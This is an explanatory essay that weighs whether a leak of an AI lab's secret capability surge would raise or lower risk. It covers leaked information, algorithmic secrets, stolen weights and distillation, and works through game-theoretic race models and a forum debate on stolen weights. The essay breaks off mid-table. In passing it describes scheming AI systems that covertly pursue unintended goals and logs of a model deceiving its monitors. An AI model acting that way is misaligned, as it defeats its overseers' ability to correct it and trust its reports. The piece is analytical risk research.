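# Would a Leak of One AI Lab's Capability Surge Make Outcomes Safer or More Dangerous?

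## What can leak from an AI lab, to whom, and what is at stake

Companies that develop advanced AI now use their models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and compare results, work that until recently needed scarce and expensive specialists. If the models become good enough at this work, one company could move far ahead of the others within months, using models that nobody outside it has tried. A *capability surge* is a rapid increase, before any public release, in what one developer's AI systems can do, coming largely from those systems doing AI research.

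News of a capability surge, or the technology behind it, could leak from an AI lab. An employee might talk to a journalist, a competitor might hire an engineer who worked on it, or an intelligence service might break into the lab's servers. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a leak would make the world safer, and much of their disagreement depends on what leaks and who gets it.

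### How a surge could happen out of sight

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, describes how a capability surge could happen. He puts the number of top researchers behind the field's biggest innovations in the "double digits". A company whose model could do research at their level might run thousands or millions of copies at once, and each generation of models would help design the next. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers put the possible speed-up at two to twenty times, but Davidson thinks it could be much larger. Computing power is the main constraint, since the company would still have to test ideas and train models on scarce chips. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would not by itself bring enormous gains. Davidson calls limited compute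 the strongest objection to his scenario, though he worries that AI researchers could find ways to get more out of the same chips.

Outsiders have so far measured a milder acceleration. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. A doubled pace is probably not a surge yet, but it suggests that AI is already speeding up AI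 development in at least one company.

Outsiders could easily miss the start of a capability surge at an AI lab. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" to mean making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it. They expect a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company with the best model can use it to get further ahead, and may then cut back on public releases to protect its advantage. Users and independent testers soon find out what a released model can do. But when a model is used only internally, outsiders learn about it only if the company chooses to disclose information, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. Otherwise, they have to judge progress from older releases.

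People who spoke to Mills for *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) said that by late November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of these people feared that the models could not be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even more would be at stake in a leak if one of the two companies got far ahead of the other.

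### Leaks of information and leaks of capability

After a *leak of information*, outsiders know that a surge is under way, or how the models behave, but cannot run or rebuild them. After a *leak of capability*, they have the models themselves, the methods for making them, or enough of their output to build something similar. Five things could leak, and each fits roughly into one of these two categories.

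The fact of the surge is the smallest of them, since one sentence can convey it. It may also be the hardest to get anyone to believe, because claims of dramatic AI progress appear constantly and an anonymous post about another breakthrough looks much like the rest.

Evidence of how the models behave, such as test results, logs, internal memos and incident records, is more persuasive. If a company says its new model is safe but its own logs show the model deceiving the people who monitor it, outside specialists can check the claim against the logs. Neither this evidence nor the bare fact of a surge would let an outsider run the model.

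*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that let a developer train a stronger model with the same computing power. Commercial pressure is leading developers to leave more of their methods unpublished, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that protecting these secrets gets less attention than protecting the models. They are also hard to protect. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on AI lab security, notes that a secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code. An engineer could memorize that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of officials in an adversarial country who pressure a visiting researcher to reveal research ideas before leaving.

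*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and RAND, the American research institute, describes them as encoding the model's core capabilities. Training a model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, but its weights can be copied like any other file, and the copy works as well as the original. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to drop its safeguards. The weights reveal much less about how the developer made the model. Banerjee estimates in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would learn the model's architecture and little else, unless the developer had trained it on internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found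 no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

The last thing that can leak is a model's outputs. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to copy much of its ability. Developers legitimately use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can use it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September 2026 and judged that the practice significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. Copiers particularly want the model's hidden reasoning, which is its working record of how it reached an answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation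 campaign* describes an attempt to extract this reasoning.

Distillation requires querying a model many times, and an unreleased model has no customers who could do this. Outsiders would see fewer of its outputs, perhaps through a leaked transcript or a partner with early access. So distillation probably matters less while a surge stays hidden than after the company starts selling the results.

Detailed proof of a capability surge can also hint at how to produce one, so information and capability cannot always be separated. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the acceleration but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Even the bare fact of a surge is of some use to a thief, because it shows which company to steal from. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* concedes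 that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection, but still argues for more disclosure.

A lab can still disclose a good deal about its AI systems without releasing their weights. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It proposes that the public should know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists should be able to study them, while terrorists still have no access to the weights.

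### Who receives the leak

The table separates four recipients. "The public and regulators" covers voters, journalists, legislators and independent scientists in their role as a check on the company. "Anyone at all" covers everyone who can read the same open publication, including criminals and terrorists. Spies who steal from the lab, by contrast, have good reason to keep what they take secret.

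| What leaks | The public and regulators can | Rival companies can | A foreign state can | Anyone at all can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact of the surge | Ask questions, investigate, pass rules | Speed up, or seek an agreement | Speed up, negotiate, spy harder or attempt sabotage | Work out which company to attack |
| Evidence of behaviour | Check safety claims and press for a halt | Look for the same faults in their own models | Judge how advanced and how risky the project is | Learn where safeguards are weak |
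| Algorithmic secrets | Do little directly | Train stronger models on the chips they have | Do the same in a national project | Improve small models |
| Weights | Test the model independently, given enough chips | Use it to speed up their own research | Run it for research, hacking or weapons work | Strip the safeguards and pass on copies |
| Model outputs | See examples of what the model can do | Distil a cheaper imitation | Distil an imitation for military or surveillance use | Reuse dangerous answers, train small imitations |

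How much a recipient gains from leaked weights depends heavily on its chips. Running a model for millions of users, or running thousands of copies as researchers, takes data centres full of specialised hardware. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be more valuable to steal. In Banerjee's example, a model that multiplies its owner's research pace by five might do the same for the thief. The thief would still need computing power for experiments, though, and a country with a fifth of the leader's chips should not expect to keep up.

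Running a research programme takes a large stock of chips, but getting a single set of instructions for making a pathogen might take very few. This is part of why it matters so much who receives a leak. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats theft by a rival superpower as concerning, but says that public release of weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat", because terrorists would then have them too and nobody could recall the copies. It also considers security that would stop the most capable states implausible, and recommends that companies aim to keep out terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

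Thiergart, whose task force works on state-proof security, thinks it is hard to achieve but worth attempting. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were only then approaching the level of security needed to stop cybercrime gangs and insiders. Stopping a government that has made the lab a priority target required security two levels higher.

### Three harms

"Safer" could mean several things here. The debate is mostly about three harms, all of which can arise before a company releases anything.

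Loss of control is the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It becomes a threat when the system is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues are especially concerned about "scheming" systems, which pursue such goals covertly. A company that unknowingly uses a scheming model for its own AI research lets that model help build its successors and gives it access to more and more of the company's resources.

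*Power concentration* means that a small group gains control over others through sole command of advanced AI. This danger remains even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains that competitors act as a check on one another because they have the expertise to spot malpractice and a reason to expose it, and because their products stop any one company from being the only source of advanced AI. Forethought was writing about a merger of projects, but a surge that leaves every competitor far behind would remove much the same checks. The research summary *AI-enabled coups* finds the risk of a coup significant, especially if one project is substantially more capable than the rest.

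Misuse is deliberate harm by someone with access to the model, such as a biological attack or a hacking campaign. Employees could misuse an internal model, so secrecy does not remove this risk. But theft probably makes it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

One leak can make some of these harms more likely and others less likely. Suppose a foreign state steals the leader's weights. The leader no longer has sole command of the technology, which lowers the risk that its executives or its government will dominate everyone else, though the foreign state may try to do so itself. Misuse becomes more likely because the foreign state can remove the model's safeguards. Loss of control probably becomes more likely too, because the theft shrinks the leader's *lead*, the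 time a follower would need to reach its present capability. Forethought argues that a smaller lead strengthens the incentive to race and leaves less room to pause when the systems become dangerous.

Suppose an employee publishes logs in which the model deceives its monitors. Regulators can step in and outside researchers can work on the fault, which should lower the risk of losing control. But every competitor can also learn from the logs how far the leader has got, and some may speed up their own work in response. Two people could agree on these effects and still disagree about whether the leak was good, because one most fears a dictatorship and the other most fears misaligned AI.

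### The two positions

People who would welcome a leak usually picture a whistleblower or a newspaper story, while people who dread one usually picture stolen model weights.

On the first view, a surge is most dangerous when it is kept secret. AI Futures Project expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the new systems were trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would be working in a hurry, with strong motives to believe that all was well. They could unknowingly give great responsibility to a misaligned system, and even if they were right to trust it, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else. On this view, openness would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety problem. It would also do less harm than it seems to, because rivals are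 already racing about as hard as they can and foreign intelligence services will find out anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. The essay asks companies to disclose this information voluntarily, but someone who accepts its reasoning can add that when a company refuses, a leak may be the only disclosure available.

On the second view, time matters most. Davidson writes that the period when the most extreme risks emerge is when "it's most important to go slowly and cautiously", but a developer can do that and keep its lead only if nobody is about to overtake it. A leak of weights or methods could erase that lead in a day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft by a key adversary could erase years of technological advantage and make a race worse. Each new holder of the technology might also cut corners on safety or use the model against other people. Even a leak of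 information carries some of this danger, since news that a surge is possible may persuade rivals to attempt one. The leaker may know only part of the situation, and cannot choose who reads the material or take it back if the decision to leak was wrong.

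## What formal models of an AI race say about leaks

Part of this disagreement is about how competitors behave once they learn how far ahead or behind they are, and researchers have been modelling that mathematically since at least 2013. These models can't predict the effects of a real leak, but the modeller has to state what each competitor wants, knows and can do, so other people can check whether the conclusions follow and dispute the assumptions.

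### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that much of the later work starts from. *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

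The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The range *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so the winner depends mostly on who skips more precautions, and the teams end up taking none.

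Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

In the **no-information** case, no team knows any capability, even its own. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the risk of disaster also rises by ε in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

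With **private information**, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take more risks than strong ones, which can be careful and still win. The equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is high only if a weak team wins, which happens only when all the others are weak too.

With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the gap *D* between the top two teams decides the outcome. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *D* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to *D*/*e* (or 1, if that is lower) without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

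For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster rises as the teams know more. With no information, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. With private information, each team's safety is half its capability, and the average risk over all possible winners is 33%. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability, and the average risk is about 42%.

Public information is not always worse than private information, however. The table applies the same formulas to some other cases.

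| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Range (*μ*) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, where the rivals are less hostile and corner-cutting matters more, public information is safer than private. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and *μ* are both low, and keeping it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can hinder trust, which matters if the teams need to reach an agreement.

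### What the model implies for a leak

Armstrong and colleagues did not write about leaks. The rest of this part extends their model, and the extension depends on a judgement about which of their numbers a leak would change.

For two bitter rivals, a leak that turns private information into public information raises the average risk from 33% to 42%. But a capability surge is not an average case, because the leader is probably far ahead. While capabilities are private, a leader with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk is 10%. If a leak makes both capabilities public and the follower's is 0.3, the follower cannot win even by taking no precautions, so the leader can take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. If the follower's is 1.6, the gap is only 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

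With these settings, exposure makes the race safer if the follower has less than half the leader's capability and more dangerous if it has more. The two cases are equally likely. Public information is worse on average only because safety cannot go above 1, so once a lead is large enough to reach that limit, a larger lead adds no safety. News that two labs are nearly level does harm in this model, but news that one lab is far ahead does not.

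A real leak would fit none of the three cases exactly. It would show the followers how capable the leader is, but the leader would still have to guess how capable they are, since they may have unreleased AI systems of their own. The formal model also fixes each team's capability in advance, so a company in it cannot respond to news of a surge by buying more chips or trying the method it has just heard about. Those responses are much of what people fear from a leak.

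A leak of capability shrinks the gap, *D*. With *e* = 1, a theft that cut *D* from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%. With *e* = 0.5, the same theft would raise it from zero to 60%.

Much of that increase comes from the leader's reaction. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader does not notice the theft, so it keeps its safety at 0.8. The thief can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the risk is about 40%. The risk reaches 80% only when both sides know that the gap has closed and both cut their precautions. However, a leader that does not notice the theft loses the race, and it may care more about losing than about the difference in risk.

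If the thief was not already competing, the theft also adds a team to the race. With public information and the settings in the first row of the table, adding a third team raises the average risk from 42% to 53%, and having five teams raises it to 67%. Publishing the weights could add more teams than one theft would, although few would have enough chips to compete for first place.

The model suggests that two leaks from the same lab could have opposite effects, depending on whether rivals learn that they are far behind or gain the means to catch up. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure *D* or *e* for real companies. It is also a simplification to treat giving up all safety as worth exactly one point of capability.

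### When luck decides part of the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the 2013 model's assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

In their version, a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)). They call *m* the *decisiveness* of the race. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the teams do. As *m* grows, the result approaches the original model, in which the smallest advantage is enough to win. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20.

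Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is worthwhile only if it makes a real difference to who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether public or private information is more dangerous. In a simulation with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that.

The explanation lies mostly with teams that are behind. When capabilities are private, a weak team cannot tell whether it has already lost, so it keeps taking risks even if the expected gain is small. A team that is far behind knows it if capabilities are public, and has little reason to take risks. Two teams that find they are close will still be tempted to undercut each other on safety. When luck plays little part in the race, each can expect to win by cutting safety slightly, so both end up cutting it a lot.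 If luck matters more, the same cut improves a team's chances much less, and even close rivals become more careful.

So it matters how decisive a capability surge would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with the final stages of a race and with established fields, where researchers know fairly well how effort turns into results. A surge would probably be highly decisive too, because a company whose models do its research can turn chips into progress more predictably than one waiting for a human insight, and each advance helps with the next. If so, the finding in favour of openness is weakest in the situation where a leak would matter most. But the surge might depend on a few experiments that happen to work, in which case luck would still matter a lot.

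The second change is to count the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety a weighted average of the two, and they find that the risk of disaster rises as the loser's weight grows. Part of the danger to each team now comes from its rival, so its own precautions protect it less and it takes fewer of them. Countries have the same reason to do too little about carbon emissions. Losers also tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions to begin with. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an opposing effect, which they find is smaller. A weak team has more reason to be careful if its choices matter even when it loses.

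Leaked model weights would probably increase the loser's weight in the formal model, because a company that loses the race can do much more damage with a copy of the leader's AI than with a mediocre one. A capability leak therefore looks bad in this model even without counting the smaller gap. An information leak need not have this effect, because the losers would still have only the AI they had before.

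Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these forces with examples from the cold war. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, the first satellite, demonstrated a real capability, but it showed that the two rivals were close, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build any.

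These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Still, the missile case suggests a difference between a rumour and a well-documented leak. Like Khrushchev's boast, an anonymous claim that one lab has made a breakthrough may lead rivals to race to close a gap that does not exist. Leaked test results or internal logs would give them a better chance of finding out how large the gap is.

A laggard that knows it is far behind also may not stand down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Although the players were not AI companies, the experiment provides evidence of how people behave, whereas the models assume that people calculate correctly.

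The effect of a leak may also depend on how hostile the competitors are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between bitter enemies, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of Stafford's work. A leak that narrowed the gap between such enemies could therefore lower the risk, contrary to what the 2013 model implies.

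### Would rivals hold back if they could trust each other?

In the models discussed so far, every competitor races and chooses only how carefully to do it. Other researchers ask whether competitors might agree to slow down. In that setting, a leak can reveal that someone has broken the agreement, or that there was never any restraint.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They begin with two assumptions common among people who favour such a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about their own survival. They argue that on these assumptions the race threatens even the likely winner. A rival that expected to lose might attack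 first. The winner would be in as much danger as anyone if it lost control of a system able to defeat a superpower's military. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home, and the country might not remain a democracy.

They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*. Each state would prefer that both hold back, and it races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to race even if it is sure the other won't. In their illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Suppose a state racing alone gets 2 and a state holding back alone gets 0, which fits their argument. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

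A leaked surge could push that estimate below the threshold. If China's government learned that an American lab was secretly automating its research, it would have good reason to think the Americans were not holding back, and it might start a race it would have preferred to avoid. But leaks can also support restraint. Katzke and Futerman include whistleblowing, outside auditors and controls built into chips among the ways to check that states are keeping an agreement. If insiders on both sides are likely to expose a secret project, each government can be a little more confident that the other is complying when no leak appears.

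Katzke and Futerman think theft poses a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal the leader's research, they can keep pace using work the leader funded. If they cannot steal it, they have more reason to attack the project before it is finished. A leak of capability might therefore prevent a war while making the race closer. On these assumptions, theft may have a benefit that most discussions of lab security leave out. The argument depends on the rival believing that superintelligence would leave it defenceless, which is a lot to assume about any government.

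Any agreement to hold back also faces a trade-off between transparency and security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but a country will refuse inspections that expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a relatively favourable case, because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites could spot and inspectors could tell apart from most civilian ones. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

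With planned inspections, both sides can negotiate what to reveal, but a leaker decides alone and may expose the lab's methods along with proof of its capabilities.

### What a leak does to an agreement

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, doubts that trust would be enough to sustain a joint pause. Gan gives the two countries prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A country with these preferences will cheat if it expects to get away with it, so the pause survives only if each side would probably learn of a secret advance in time to respond.

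Exposure may not have to be probable to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of exposure within the available time makes cheating not worthwhile, because a country that gets caught ends up in a costly race. Gan finds that the cost of official monitoring limits how long an agreement can last, and frequent leaks could provide some of the needed exposure for free. However, Gan assumes that every report of cheating is true, and leaks may be false. And with a 32% chance of exposure, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three.

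A leak of capability would weaken the same agreement by leaving less time to respond. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of discoveries to absorb, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. In the simplest version of the formula, a theft that halved the capability gap would reduce those twelve months to about eight. The time falls by less than half because the follower would have absorbed some of the stolen knowledge anyway.

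Part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is about secrecy inside companies. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can keep AI level with safety, or they can race. A firm sees its rival's new model only after a delay, because the rival uses it internally first.

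The delay before a rival can react gives a firm time to race secretly. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is twelve months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that the length of the delay matters only when getting ahead of safety is moderately dangerous, in which case the firms can pace themselves only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is low, they will not pace themselves whatever the delay, and when it is high, they can do so even with a long one. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

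Leaks would also shorten the delay, which is a reason to expect some good from them, mainly because the fear of a leak can prevent a secret surge. In the intermediate case, the firms pace themselves because each will race at full speed as soon as it sees that the other has cheated, so a leak that reveals a surge sets off the race. Racing remains an equilibrium at every length of delay, so even complete openness would not guarantee that the firms slowed down.

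An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), looks at news that a rival has stopped. If such news travels very slowly, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival finding out in time to stop too, and both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps. But if each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational and might stop at all, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping early becomes worthwhile again only when news travels faster still.

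Leaks are probably better at revealing surges than at confirming pauses. An employee can prove that a powerful model exists by releasing its test results, but no document can prove that a company has no secret project. Companies that rely mainly on leaks may therefore hear often that rivals are speeding up but rarely get trustworthy evidence that they are slowing down.

The number of competitors also matters in a newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. A leak that let new competitors in might have a similar effect, but the comparison is loose because stealing a model does not redistribute the industry's chips. When the market is large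 enough, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Evidence that the technology is dangerous might not stop such firms, because they were already racing despite an expected loss.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, show that rivals can sometimes avoid a race through a bargain in which the leader shares certain discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A laggard that steals these discoveries gets them without promising anything. Theft could therefore shrink the lead and also leave the leader with less to trade for the laggard's restraint.

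### What the models leave out

The strongest argument for a leak is that outsiders, such as regulators, courts or independent scientists, could act on it to make the leader's AI safer. The 2013 model does not include these outsiders. In the model, public information means only that competitors know each other's capabilities.

Suppose two bitter rivals are 0.2 apart in capability, so the risk of disaster is 80%, and a leak leads to a law requiring a safety level of at least 0.5 from both. The follower can no longer go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win, and the risk falls to 30%. If the law binds only the leader, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the risk is still about 70%. This small addition to the model suggests that if a leak led to rules for every serious competitor, the rules could do far more good than the leak did harm. Rules in one country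 would help much less if the nearest rival was in another.

The teams in the 2013 model also know exactly how safe they are. A real company may be wrong about this, especially if its AI is misaligned and hides the fact. Suppose a leader with a gap of 0.8 believes its safety level is 0.8 when it is really 0.4, so the true risk is 60%. If leaked logs exposed the fault and let the company fix it, but also helped a rival narrow the gap to 0.6, the leader would aim for a safety level of 0.6 and actually reach it. The risk would fall to 40% despite the closer race. With a small enough error, or a leak that helped the rival enough, the risk would rise instead. Whether a leak reduces risk may therefore depend on how badly companies misjudge their own systems, and none of these race models offers a way to estimate that.

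The models also omit misuse. In them, everyone who obtains the technology is trying to win a race and would prefer to avoid a disaster. Terrorists who downloaded leaked weights would not share that preference, so the models probably understate the harm from making weights public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model fixes in advance what each state knows and how much it can spend, and they suggest that future models let states spy on one another, disclose their progress or stay out of the race. Predicting the effects of a leak would require most of those additions. They also warn in their summary against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

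The 2013 model omits power concentration, and of its omissions this one matters most to the case in favour of leaks. The only bad outcome in the model is a disaster caused by unsafe AI, and enmity counts only as a motive for cutting corners. By that measure, a race is safest when one team is too far ahead to be challenged, and a theft that lets a rival catch up can only do harm. Someone who fears that the winner would use its AI to rule everyone else will see the same lead as a danger. Katzke and Futerman include this danger, and they think racing makes it worse, because a project that moves quickly and in secret gives the public no say in how its owners will use what they build.

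## What stolen weights would do to the leader's time and incentives

In the race models, a theft reduces safety by shrinking the gap between leader and follower. These models do not give the number of months the leader would lose, which depends heavily on how many chips the thief has. Trevor Levin, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt argued about this on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Levin thought it very important to prevent the theft of an AI model capable of starting a surge. Habryka wasn't sure that protecting such a model would even make a race less dangerous.

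### How many months the leader loses

In Levin's example, a company or country called X has a model that can automate about 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs four months to train a much better model and another four to reach superintelligence. Its rival, Y, has a fifth of X's computing power. Levin assumes that research speed is proportional to computing power, so each step takes Y 20 months. If Y steals X's current model, it can start on the first step immediately. Otherwise, it must first spend about 18 months building an equally good model.

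X finishes in month 8. Y finishes in month 40 with the theft and in month 58 without it, so X could delay finishing by 32 months in the first case and 50 in the second before Y caught up. The table extends the example to rivals with more chips. Its last column gives the share of computing power that X could devote to safety work throughout and still finish at the same time as Y.

| Y's computing power | Does Y steal the model? | Y finishes in | Time X can spare | Share X can spend on safety |
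|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of X's | No | Month 58 | 50 months | 86% |
| A fifth of X's | Yes | Month 40 | 32 months | 80% |
| Half of X's | No | Month 34 | 26 months | 76% |
| Half of X's | Yes | Month 16 | 8 months | 50% |
| Equal to X's | No | Month 26 | 18 months | 69% |
| Equal to X's | Yes | Month 8 | None | None |

X always loses the same 18 months to a theft, because Y would have needed that long to build the model on its own. If X has *k* times as much computing power as Y, it can spare 8(*k* − 1) months after the theft. X therefore still has plenty of time if it has far more computing power than Y, but if the two have equal computing power, the theft erases X's whole lead.

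Chips may protect the leader less than this suggests. If research speed rose only with the square root of computing power, a rival with a fifth of X's chips would take 2.2 times as long as X to do the same research, instead of five times as long. It would finish about 18 months after the theft, so X could spare 10 months instead of 32.

Y might also steal more than once. Suppose X trains its intermediate model by month 4 and Y steals that too. Y then has only one 20-month step left and finishes in month 24, which cuts X's spare time from 32 months to 16. X could avoid this loss by doing its careful work before it trains the intermediate model, but it would then have a weaker AI to study and to help with the research.

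In Levin's example, X knows about the theft. A leader that didn't know would still believe it had 50 months to spare. If it used 40 of them, it would finish in month 48, eight months after Y.

### When the leader cannot see its rival

The central estimates suggest that X, the leader, could survive the theft if it has five times as many chips as Y. But Levin worries that neither side knows these numbers. X is 80% confident that each of its own steps will take 2 to 8 months, while Y, which knows less about X, estimates 1 to 16 months. Y has a fifth as many chips, so the ranges for its steps are five times as long, at 10 to 40 months by Y's estimate and 5 to 80 months by X's.

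Levin then uses 5 to 80 months as X's estimate of when Y will have superintelligence, and concludes that both sides would think Y could easily win. But that range covers only one of the two steps Y must complete. Adding up the ends of the ranges for both steps gives 10 to 160 months for Y and 4 to 16 for X. Y wins only if it is close to its fastest while X is close to its slowest, which is possible but less likely than Levin implies. Levin also writes that X would be confident of having 17 months without the theft and only 5 with it. Counting both steps changes these to 22 and 10 months, which leaves the difference at 12 months.

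The rough probabilities below come from treating each corrected range as the middle 80% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They also assume that a project's two steps are fast or slow together, and that X's speed is unrelated to Y's.

| | After the theft | Without the theft |
|---|---|---|
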